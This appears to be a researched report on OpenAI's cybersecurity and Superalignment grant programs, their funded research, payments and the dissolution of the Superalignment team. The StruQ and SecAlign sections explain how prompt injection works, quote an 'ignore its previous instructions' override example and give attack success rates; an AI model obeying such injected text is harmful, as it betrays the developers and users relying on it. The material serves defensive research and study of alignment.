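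All of this also applies to the $1 billion, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes as credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI at least set a date for defenders to use it, which is a more meaningful measure than the number of credits it hands out. But a small water utility may not have anyone to act on what the models find. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many such organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend.

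## What the cybersecurity grants produced

Nearly all the traceable results come from the eight projects OpenAI named in 2024. Judging by published acknowledgments and OpenAI's page, the program helped produce a defense against prompt injection, some privacy software and a set of training materials. It probably also supported a method for protecting private training data and a study of AI agents that defend computer networks.

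### Why a model follows instructions in its data

David Wagner's lab at Berkeley left the fullest record. The lab studied applications that combine a developer's instruction with text from somebody else. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that asks a model whether an email is trying to sell something, yes or no. The program pastes the email below the question and sends both to the model as one piece of text. If a salesman ends his email by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and answer "no", the model may well do so.

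The model makes this mistake because it receives a single sequence of words, with nothing to show that the developer wrote the beginning and a stranger wrote the end. Standard training also rewards the model for following instructions wherever they appear in the text.

Telephone exchanges once had the same problem. They used a 2600-hertz tone to signal that a caller had hung up, and sent it over the same line as the caller's voice. A hobbyist found that he could make free calls by playing the tone into the handset with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, so that callers could no longer imitate them. Wagner's lab wanted to do the same for language models.

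### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

One of StruQ's two parts is the front end, an ordinary program that takes the instruction and the data separately and puts reserved markers between them. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary.

The other part is a model trained to respect the boundary. Chen and colleagues started from a public collection of instructions with good answers, and left half the examples unchanged so that the model would stay useful. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction from a different example to that data but kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct one. They put a fake answer before about half of the added instructions, to imitate attackers who try to make the model treat its first task as finished. The added instructions were of the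 same kind as the real ones, so the model had to learn to tell them apart by position rather than content.

The researchers applied this to two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on 208 tasks that included data. In each attack, they injected text meant to make the model print a particular word. They put this text at the end of the data, where it is most likely to work.

StruQ was very effective against attacks written by hand. The best of them succeeded 96% of the time on both undefended models and at most 2% of the time after StruQ training. Warning the model not to follow instructions in the data did much less, reducing the success rate of one strong attack on Llama from 96% to 83%.

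StruQ did worse against optimized attacks, in which software searches for wording that works on a particular task. The strongest still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%. These attacks take over a hundred times as much computing as the others, and the strongest requires access to the model's internals, which many real attackers would not have. Still, the worst-case failure rate is too high to rely on StruQ alone.

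The training had little effect on the models' usefulness. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each model's answers on 805 tasks with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 67.2% of these comparisons before the training and 67.6% after it, while Mistral's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. A more practical limit is that StruQ suits applications whose developers can supply instructions and data separately, since people using an ordinary chatbot are unlikely to label which parts of their messages are data.

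In the StruQ paper's acknowledgments, Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI and eight other supporters, including the National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy, but they don't name the grant program. OpenAI's page says Wagner's lab works on the problem StruQ addresses, so the grant very likely paid for some of the work, though how much is unknown.

### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer too

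The lab's next defense worked better, but OpenAI has a weaker claim to it. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) thanks a research program linked to Meta, along with the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM, but does not mention OpenAI. Several of its authors worked at Meta, including the lead author, who also had a post at Berkeley. SecAlign is best seen as a continuation of work that OpenAI had helped fund.

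It starts from a weakness in StruQ, which trains the model only on the right answer. A language model with a vocabulary of V words can produce V<sup>L</sup> different answers that are L words long, so training can make the right answer more likely and hardly affect the answer the attacker wants. A system that chooses between a few labels doesn't have this problem, because making one label more likely makes the others less likely.

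SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same attacked input. One answers the real instruction and the other answers the injected one, and the model learns to prefer the first. The method, direct preference optimization, is a relative of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. It minimizes this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(g \mid x)}{\pi_0(g \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right)$$

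x is the attacked input, g is the answer to the real instruction and b is the answer to the injected one. π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and π₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. The quantity gets smaller as g becomes more likely and b less likely than they were before this training. Measuring both against the original model helps keep the training from changing the model too much.

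A short program can assemble all of SecAlign's pairs of better and worse answers, whereas RLHF needs people to judge which answer is better. Each injected instruction comes from another example in the training set, which already includes an answer to it.

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five open models with the same 208 tasks, using three hand-written and three optimized attacks. The hand-written attacks never succeeded. The table gives the success rate of the strongest optimized attack on the two models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

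| Model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign made neither model less useful in a similar comparison, in which a GPT-4 model judged the answers. StruQ had lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

These results are impressive, but the tests were narrow. Each task had one legitimate instruction, whereas an AI agent may receive many during a conversation. SecAlign also worked best when the injected text came at the end of the data, as it usually had in training. The researchers did not consider SecAlign sufficient by itself and recommended combining it with other measures, such as software that detects attacks.

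*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a successor, addressed some of these problems. Its training varies where the injected instruction appears. It also uses the model's own answers as examples instead of answers from the collection, so that the model learns the security rule without picking up a new writing style. The defense requires no extra computation after training.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) report that stronger tests in 2025 got past defenses of this kind. Prompt injection was still a problem in 2026. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, cites a May 2026 paper on prompt injection against the AI tools that security teams use. Training a model to ignore injected instructions makes attacks harder, but it would be unwise to rely on that training alone when a model can read strangers' messages and act freely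 on private files.

### Keeping private images out of a model

Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth worked on protecting training data. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense whose aim matches OpenAI's account of the grant. The paper probably came out of the program, though OpenAI's page doesn't mention it.

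The paper concerns attacks that reconstruct a neural network's training images. For example, a hospital might train a network on patients' scans and let outsiders query it. An attacker submits other images, records the network's outputs, and trains a second network to reconstruct images from those outputs. This can succeed because ordinary networks retain far more detail about their training images than they need.

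Earlier defenses mostly added noise, penalized memorization or mixed fake images into the training data, which usually reduced accuracy or speed. The Dartmouth team instead changed the network's structure, inserting layers between the ordinary ones that describe their input using only a few elements from a large dictionary of visual features. Each added layer balances the error in rebuilding its input against the amount of detail it passes on. Fine detail that doesn't help much with the rebuilding is lost, so even a perfect attacker could recover only a simplified image.

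The researchers compared this design with nine alternatives, including a network with no defense, on five sets of images that ranged from celebrities' faces to medical scans. They gave the attackers a lot of help, including real examples from the training data in some tests. Their network was about as accurate as the alternatives or more accurate, and the attackers' reconstructions were 1.1 to 18.3 times worse than with other leading defenses, depending on the test and the measure of quality. The team used standard settings, and its research code ran slightly faster than the best recent competitor.

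These networks classify images, so the results don't show that the method would protect private text in a large language model's training data, a problem closer to OpenAI's own.

### Language models as network defenders

OpenAI said that Alvaro Cardenas's group at UC Santa Cruz would compare language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and study how the two could work together to defend a network. Castro, Campbell and colleagues, including Cardenas, did both in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). OpenAI's page names the project but not the paper, though the two match closely enough that they are very probably linked.

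The study used a simulated network from a public competition. Five defending agents each guard part of the network. An attacker starts from a contractor's system, and ordinary users occasionally let it in further by falling for a phishing message. The defenders lose points whenever users can't work, whether the attacker caused the disruption or a defender took a computer offline to repair it.

At each step, the researchers gave the language model a written description of its part of the network, and it replied with an action and a reason. The defenders could also exchange eight-bit messages in a format the researchers designed. The messages showed how badly compromised the sender's area was, whether the sender had noticed attacks coming from elsewhere, and whether it was busy.

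The team trained by reinforcement learning scored better than the team made up only of language models. It was also about 104 times faster, averaging 45 seconds per simulation, compared with about 78 minutes for GPT-4o mini, the fastest language model in the study. The 45 seconds excludes training time, which is one of the trained agents' main disadvantages. The researchers also told the language models nothing about the scoring, because they wanted to see how the models would behave in a realistic incident. Each setup had only two runs of 500 steps, so small differences in score mean little.

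Language models also need no special training for a new network, and they give reasons that a person can check. Those reasons can reveal misunderstandings. One model treated the action "Remove" as disconnecting a computer until the researchers explained that it meant deleting malicious processes.

In tests that teamed one language model with four trained agents, OpenAI's o3-mini lost the fewest points of the models tested but was also the slowest. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the ranking is out of date. The difference in speed between language models and trained agents may last longer, because a small program trained for one task computes far less at each step than a general language model.

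### A vulnerability study that newer models have overtaken

The Boston University group that OpenAI supported published a well-known test of language models, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, in December 2023. It should not count as a product of the grant, because Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) credit the National Science Foundation and the Red Hat Collaboratory, and OpenAI's page doesn't mention the paper. The test still illustrates the problem the group set out to solve with OpenAI's help.

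The researchers assembled 228 pieces of code. They wrote 48 themselves and took 30 from real software, in both cases pairing code that had a flaw with code that didn't. The other 150 were altered versions with changes that would not have fooled a human expert, such as new variable names or extra spaces. The researchers asked eight models whether each piece had a particular flaw, and checked the explanations as well as the answers.

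GPT-4 did best, but its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. On the 48 handwritten pieces of code, it was right 27 times when the researchers simply asked whether the flaw was present, barely better than guessing. With worked examples and step-by-step guidance, it was right 43 times. Changing names or adding library functions led GPT-4 to give wrong answers in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%. Some models were more likely to call a dangerous function safe if its name included the words "non vulnerable". All the models made mistakes on the real software, often reporting flaws that programmers had already fixed.

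Ullah and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready to detect vulnerabilities, which was fair for the models of 2023 but is no longer true. By March 2025 OpenAI was reporting that its models had found vulnerabilities in open source software. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice, which *SoK* cites, on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave". By then companies such as Trail of Bits were using OpenAI's credits for this kind of work.

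The distinction between a right answer and a right explanation is still useful. So are the pairs of flawed and repaired code, because they help detect false alarms, which waste programmers' time. Anyone repeating the test needs new examples, though. Ullah and colleagues chose real flaws from 2023 so that the models they tested could not have seen them in training, but models trained since then may have seen both the flaws and the published test.

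### Who has used the work

Several months after the first version of StruQ appeared, OpenAI researchers proposed a very similar idea, the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's instructions priority over text returned by tools. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalization of StruQ with more than two levels, but OpenAI may not have gotten the idea from them, since others were also working on separating instructions from data. In its March 2025 update, OpenAI credited the grant program with "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code and autonomous defense, but did not identify any grantee's method that it had adopted.

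SecAlign has the best evidence of use outside OpenAI. Chen and colleagues report using an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter model, which they call the first open model of commercial quality with a built-in defense against prompt injection. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), which the US Military Academy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA helped fund, cites the Santa Cruz study.

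OpenAI's own page links two of the other projects to resources the public can use. Mithril Security released code and a technical paper for running language models inside protected hardware, which OpenAI called a proof of concept. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop and a starter kit of free tools, with a particular focus on training intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University and people who investigate atrocities. OpenAI did not say how many people had used either project's resources.

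OpenAI listed no public result for the remaining two projects, at Coguard and MIT. In October 2023, the MIT researchers published *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*, on using language model agents to test networks. Its subject is close to their grant's, but OpenAI doesn't present the paper as a result of the grant.

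## The Superalignment Fast Grants: terms, applicants and recipients

OpenAI's largest grant program of 2023 was for research on systems that nobody had built yet, whereas the cybersecurity grants mostly paid for work on existing software and models. On 14 December, OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for technical research on keeping superhuman AI aligned and safe. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the $150,000 Superalignment Fellowship, half of which was for computing and research.

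Applicants had a little over nine weeks to apply, until 18 February 2024, according to OpenAI's application page. OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks, by 17 March.

### How the program came about

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, had a leading part in setting up the program. He announced it with the words "Excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for the support. OpenAI also listed him first among the announcement's 18 contributors, ahead of Leike, and the list isn't alphabetical. Another contributor was Chris Clark, whom the nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists as its treasurer and secretary. It is less clear who chose the winners.

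OpenAI had changed its plan shortly before the launch. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk to machine learning researchers dated 9 December, Collin Burns of the Superalignment team promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes (Burns, 2023). The prizes were to go to the best work over the next year that built on a forthcoming paper by the team. According to a note added to the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. Less than $1 million of the increase in grants from $7 million to $10 million was therefore new money.

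The change from prizes to grants probably helped the newcomers to alignment whom OpenAI wanted to attract. Researchers competing for a prize must find money for salaries and computing elsewhere, because a prize pays only for finished work. A grant pays in advance, and the funder bears the loss if the project fails. The grants were also open to several kinds of alignment research, while the prizes would have rewarded work on the subject of one paper.

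### What OpenAI wanted people to study

That subject, weak-to-strong generalization, still came first on OpenAI's list. It starts from the weakness of RLHF described earlier, that people may be unable to judge what a much smarter system does. Researchers couldn't test this directly in 2023, because they had no superhuman models. Burns and his colleagues instead used a small model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. Burns described the experiment on a typical language task:

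1. The team fine-tuned a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers. It then got a little over 60% of new questions right. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The team fine-tuned GPT-4 on correct answers too, to estimate the best it could do.
3. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.

GPT-4 did much better than the small model that supervised it, so it had not simply learned to copy that model. It still did clearly worse than when it learned from correct answers. The same pattern appeared across 22 language classification tasks and with models of many sizes.

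The team also reduced the gap by changing the training to encourage confident predictions from the strong model, even where they differed from its supervisor's. With this change, a supervisor that was right about 60% of the time could train a strong model that was right more than 80% of the time. Burns presented the method as a proof of concept and expected other researchers to find better ones.

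The results were weaker for reward models, which RLHF depends on, so the team still did not know how to make all of RLHF work with a weak supervisor. The experiment may also have been too easy, because GPT-4 had not been trained to predict smaller models' outputs, whereas future models will probably be very good at imitating people, including their mistakes. A superhuman model might therefore copy its supervisor's errors more closely than GPT-4 did.

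An audience member pointed out that the researchers knew how well GPT-4 had done because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system. Burns suggested checking how many different ways of generalizing would fit the training data. If several fit and their predictions differ widely, people shouldn't trust the one the model happens to have learned. Burns left most of this to future work.

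*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by the Superalignment team, connects its research to Sutskever and Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher. Its techniques were meant to help align the first model that could do machine learning and alignment research by itself. The paper lists scalable oversight and adversarial training as other methods for the same step, so grants in those areas would also have supported the plan.

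Besides scalable oversight, OpenAI named these other directions:

- **Interpretability**, including whether an understanding of a model's internals could be used to build an "AI lie detector".
- **Honesty**, or how to get a model to tell people what it actually knows.
- **Chain-of-thought faithfulness**, the question of whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer.
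- **Adversarial robustness**, meaning resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail.
- **Evals and testbeds**, which are tests of what models do and controlled settings for running them.

The list was not exhaustive, and applicants could propose something else.

Burns thought weak-to-strong generalization suited outsiders especially well. It needed little computing power, it resembled ordinary machine learning research more than any other alignment direction Burns knew of, and many ideas from related fields were still untried. OpenAI was also about to release code for it. All of this would help bring people into the field, but it would do less to widen the range of ideas, since anyone who took up the first item on the list would be extending a line of work OpenAI had just introduced.

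### Overhead, payment and reporting

For colleges and universities, OpenAI limited indirect costs to 10% of a project's direct costs. The limit applies to the direct costs and not to the whole grant, so a laboratory with a $200,000 grant would have somewhat more than $180,000 to spend. If D is the direct cost, then

$$D + 0.1D = 200{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{200{,}000}{1.1} \approx 181{,}800.$$

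The university could keep the other $18,200 for overhead. If it charged 60% instead, a plausible rate for an American research contract, overhead would take $75,000 and leave $125,000 for the research. The cap would therefore give this laboratory about $57,000 more at no extra cost to OpenAI.

Universities don't always accept such low rates, and OpenAI told applicants to confirm the policy with their institutions before applying. It also expected universities to classify most of the money they received as a "gift", which would have made a low rate easier to agree on.

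OpenAI asked for little in return. Grantees were expected to email a brief progress update every quarter. At the end of the grant, they were to send a write-up, usually the papers they had written, and publish their results or make them available in some other way. OpenAI published a sample grant agreement but warned that the terms for universities would differ, so it is unclear how binding these expectations were. The quarterly emails would be the best record of what happened to each project, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of them, or a summary.

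After giving an applicant preliminary approval, OpenAI confirmed the details, carried out final checks and asked the recipient to sign an agreement. It aimed to finish all this and transfer the money within a month. If OpenAI had kept to both deadlines, the last recipients would have had their money by about 17 April 2024, two months after applications closed.

Applicants had to say how many years they needed and give a budget and milestones for each. OpenAI might pay a multi-year grant in yearly installments after a light review of progress. The first of these reviews would have come due well after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024.

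OpenAI wrote in its answers to applicants' questions that it hoped to pay students their computing money directly, so that they could decide how to use it without going through their universities. A student who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant instead. The student fellowship was for one year at first, and OpenAI hoped to continue it if it went well.

OpenAI also planned to hold office hours and to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others working on alignment. For someone new to the field, regular contact with experienced researchers could be nearly as valuable as the money. That contact also depended much more on the people who had started the program than the money did.

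### 50 grants from 2,700 applicants

The only selection figures come from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), which employs one of the recipients, the computer scientist Zhiyuan Li. TTIC's *Research Highlight* on Li reports that 50 of 2,700 applicants received funding. That 1.9% acceptance rate was lower than the cybersecurity grants' but higher than the public-input program's. Both counts are round numbers, and the profile doesn't specify whether the 50 included student fellowships.

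If OpenAI awarded the full $10 million to 50 applicants, the average grant was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range. Few grants could have been near the $2 million maximum, since even one of that size would have reduced the average for the other 49 to about $163,000.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people follow AI safety, a commenter on Yadav's post about the program urged existing alignment organizations and independent researchers to apply. The commenter argued that the effective altruism movement might run short of money as it grew and would need outside funders. An established group that took this advice would have competed with the newcomers OpenAI hoped to attract.

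Reviewing every application in four weeks, or 20 working days, would mean getting through 135 a day. OpenAI expected many applicants and asked them to keep the main application short, describing their background, what they would do and why it mattered for alignment. Longer material could go in attachments.

One critic thought the application form should have asked more about priorities, to make applicants consider which alignment problems others were neglecting. This criticism has some merit for a program for newcomers, because a good researcher from another field may propose a technically impressive project on a question that matters little. A few extra questions might reveal this before anyone spends $200,000 on the project.

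The reply was that extra questions would defeat the purpose of a fast program and make applying more like applying to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. On this view, a form should collect only what reviewers need to identify the best applicants quickly. Teaching applicants what to value is a separate job, and the critic had underestimated the drawbacks of using the form to do it.

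The reply is more convincing because so many people applied. One more hour of work for each of the 2,700 applicants would have added up to more than a year of full-time work, about 98% of it done by people who got no grant. Reading the extra answers, at ten minutes per application, would have taken the reviewers another 450 hours and made the four-week promise very hard to keep. The critic's questions would make more sense in a second round, after the reviewers had cut the 2,700 applications to perhaps 150. OpenAI already planned to contact the applicants it had preliminarily approved, but only to confirm details.

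### Who received the money

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients. Li's award is the best documented. TTIC reports that Li and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University jointly received a Fast Grant in April 2024. The date doesn't show whether OpenAI met its 17 March deadline, because Li and Arora may have heard privately before then.

Li and Arora proposed to study the theory of weak-to-strong generalization. Li explained that in OpenAI's experiments a strong model had outperformed its weak supervisor, but simple fine-tuning had not brought out the strong model's full capabilities. They wanted to understand why the effect occurs and to design algorithms that make better use of it. Li's main field was the theory of deep learning, so this was the kind of move into alignment that OpenAI had hoped to fund.

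Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, received $200,000. The nonprofit paid that university exactly the same amount in 2024.

The tax return is the fullest source for the rest. In it, OpenAI reported 14 Superalignment payments to 13 American institutions. The table matches the payments with researchers where there is evidence.

| Institution | Amount reported for 2024 | Researcher and project |
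|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 | Not identified |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Not identified |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Not identified |
| Harvard University | $518,000 | Not identified |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Sanjeev Arora, with Li: theory of weak-to-strong generalization |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Not identified |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 | Zhiyuan Li, with Arora: the same project |
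| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Yu Meng, project not identified |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | Not identified |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 | Not identified |
| University of Michigan | $102,000 | Not identified |
| Cornell University | $150,000 | Not identified, matches the value of one fellowship |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | Not identified, matches the value of one fellowship |
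| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Not identified |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** | |

Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon together received 39% of this money. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for open language models, was the only recipient outside higher education. Payments ranged from just above the advertised minimum of $100,000 to less than half the maximum.

The 14 payments don't correspond one to one with 14 of the 50 awards. Li and Arora shared one grant but worked at two institutions, and each institution received a payment. It is not known how they divided the money, and Princeton's $420,000 may include grants to other researchers. A large payment to one university could also cover several awards, though OpenAI listed two payments to Michigan separately.

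If the payments were 14 separate awards, the other 36 would have shared $5.07 million, an average of about $141,000 each, which is less than one student fellowship. That is possible if many of the remaining grants were close to the minimum, but more likely the larger payments covered several projects or OpenAI did not award the whole $10 million.

The table could also be missing any individuals and foreign organizations that received grants, because the nonprofit reported no grants to either group in 2024. The program was open to individuals, and OpenAI had hoped to pay students part of their fellowships directly. If it paid students directly that year, the money came from somewhere other than the nonprofit. Grants paid in yearly installments could add further amounts after 2024.

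### How much came from Schmidt

OpenAI described the program as a partnership with Schmidt but did not say how much each side would pay. In another comment under Yadav's post, someone claimed, without giving a source, that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, provided at least half of the money and that OpenAI publicized and administered the program.

The nonprofit's accounts are some evidence for this. OpenAI reported $5,023,159 in contributions to the nonprofit in 2023, the year of the launch, and less than $5,000 in each of 2021, 2022 and 2024. The nonprofit reported $4.927 million in Superalignment grants in 2024. A $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain both figures. If so, the nonprofit passed on Schmidt's half, and OpenAI's business was responsible for the other half.

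Two other entries in the same return make this less certain. Under American accounting rules, a charity must record money given for a particular purpose as restricted until the money is spent. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a funder database that labels 2023 grants as 2024, lists none from 2023 for superalignment, so the nonprofit apparently spent nothing on the program that year. A gift from Schmidt for the program should therefore have appeared as restricted money at the start of 2024, but the nonprofit reported none.

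The other entry is part of a test of whether a charity has broad public support. A charity adds up its contributions over five years and reports how much any private donor gave beyond 2% of its total support. For OpenAI's nonprofit, 2% was about $177,000. A $5 million gift from Schmidt or a private foundation should have produced an entry of about $4.8 million, but the nonprofit entered zero.

The return does not name the donor, and neither entry rules out Schmidt. Schmidt could have given the money without formal restrictions and through a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor keeps at a public charity. Gifts from public charities are exempt from the 2% limit. The nonprofit may also have filled in the form incorrectly.

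Alternatively, Schmidt may have paid recipients directly, and the nonprofit's $4.927 million may have been OpenAI's half. Both explanations are consistent with a roughly equal split, but the split is unconfirmed. If the forum comment is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million of the $10 million.

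## The end of the Superalignment team and the fate of its grants

Li and Arora won their grant in April 2024. In May OpenAI dissolved the team that had designed the program, so most of the funded research took place afterward. The grants seem to have continued. OpenAI's nonprofit paid out nearly half of the $10 million that year, but there is little public evidence about whether the rest was paid or whether grantees received the contact and further funding OpenAI had offered.

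### From the awards to the dissolution

The team had in practice lost one of its two leaders before the program opened. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the nonprofit's board, voted to fire Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), people familiar with the team's work said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving. OpenAI announced the grants three weeks later.

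In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, who had done much to set up the program. Sutskever's formal departure became public in mid-May. On 15 May Leike wrote on X only that he had resigned, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. That news came out on 17 May, the same day Leike gave his reasons for resigning.

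Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. In posts quoted by The Blaze, he argued that OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment, and doubted that it was on course to get these problems right. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

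Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, strong security and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models it was already developing, and less on theoretical ways of making later, more powerful models safe. If he was right, OpenAI was also moving away from the kind of research it had just paid outsiders to do. One such project, Li and Arora's theoretical work on supervising superhuman models, was a few weeks old at most.

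John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which cites a report in Wired. Other research groups absorbed the rest of the team's work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its broader research arm. The move is defensible because people who work beside the teams training new models have more chance to influence them. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

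The outside grants still needed someone to answer grantees' questions, read their reports and approve the next payments, and OpenAI had just broken up the group most likely to do it. Schulman had also left OpenAI by late August, as had Burns, who had presented the weak-to-strong research to other scientists, according to Fortune (2024).

### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI's other public promise of resources was the one it made when it created the team in July 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate this. It could have meant any of these:

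- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year, adding up to 20%
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the total in the fourth

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

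Most of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he was no longer there to make them. But another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That fits the most generous reading of the pledge, under which OpenAI would still have been on schedule in May 2024. But under that reading, most of the computing power would have arrived in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, more than two years after the team ended.

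OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI had announced the 20% in 2023 as a contribution to superalignment. "Safety efforts" is a broader category that could include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which makes 20% easier to reach. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check either promise.

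Kahn's sources were anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested shares if they criticized the company, though Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements. Still, several people gave similar accounts, and Leike complained about computing power under his own name, which is strong evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to the team.

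There is no comparable testimony about the grants. The same agreements may have discouraged former employees from giving any, and the grantees had reason to stay on good terms with a funder. Most of the evidence about payment therefore comes from tax returns.

### What a tax return can show

Superalignment money could have come from OpenAI's nonprofit, from its business or from Schmidt, and the public evidence would be different in each case.

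If the nonprofit paid, the grant should be in its annual return (Form 990), with the recipient's name if it was an American organization. For foreign recipients, the public copy gives only a region, a purpose and an amount. If OpenAI's business paid, there may be no public record, since a private company does not have to publish its gifts.

If Schmidt paid recipients directly, whether there is a public record depends on how he paid. A private foundation must list each grant in its return. The charity behind a donor-advised fund also lists the fund's grants, but not which donor recommended them. A payment from a personal account would leave no public record on Schmidt's side. The recipients' returns would not help much, because charities can remove donors' names from the public copies. The public copy of OpenAI's own 2023 return gives neither the name of its large donor nor the size of the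 gift, only the word "restricted".

OpenAI named all ten teams that received its public-input grants, so those grants can be used to test how much a return reveals. The 2023 return lists seven American organizations that received between $100,000 and $110,000 each, for a total of $748,000, under labels such as "Democratic AI Inputs Grant" and "Inclusive.AI Gifts". Harvard, Michigan and the University of Illinois Foundation each received $110,000, which would fit a $100,000 grant plus 10% for overhead.

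The nonprofit also reported $326,046 in grants to Europe and East Asia, which it described as funding for experiments in democratic processes for AI. Together with the American payments, these grants total $1.07 million, slightly more than the $1 million OpenAI had announced. The foreign grants included $38,046 to one person in East Asia, so the nonprofit was able to pay individuals abroad.

The return accounts for 49% of the sum announced for the Superalignment grants, compared with the whole sum announced for a program that the nonprofit paid for.

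The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) repeats a claim from The New Yorker that OpenAI had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its returns. This is only partly right for 2024. OpenAI did drop the word "safely", which it had used the year before, from the first page's brief description of its mission or most significant activities. But its longer account of its work still named AI alignment and AI safety research among the things it had funded.

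### Whether OpenAI paid the awards

OpenAI very likely paid most or all of the $4.927 million in Superalignment grants on the 2024 return by the end of that year. The nonprofit should have listed any grants it had recorded but not yet paid as a debt, but it left the line for grants payable blank. It did report $571,971 in other bills and accrued expenses. Even if all of that was unpaid Superalignment money, the nonprofit had already paid at least $4.355 million. Its total assets also fell by $8 million during the year, about what one would expect after $7.6 million in grants.

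It is less clear whether OpenAI kept paying grants after it dissolved the team, because the return lists the year of each grant but not the month. OpenAI had aimed to transfer the money by about 17 April. If it did, it made all 14 payments while the team still existed.

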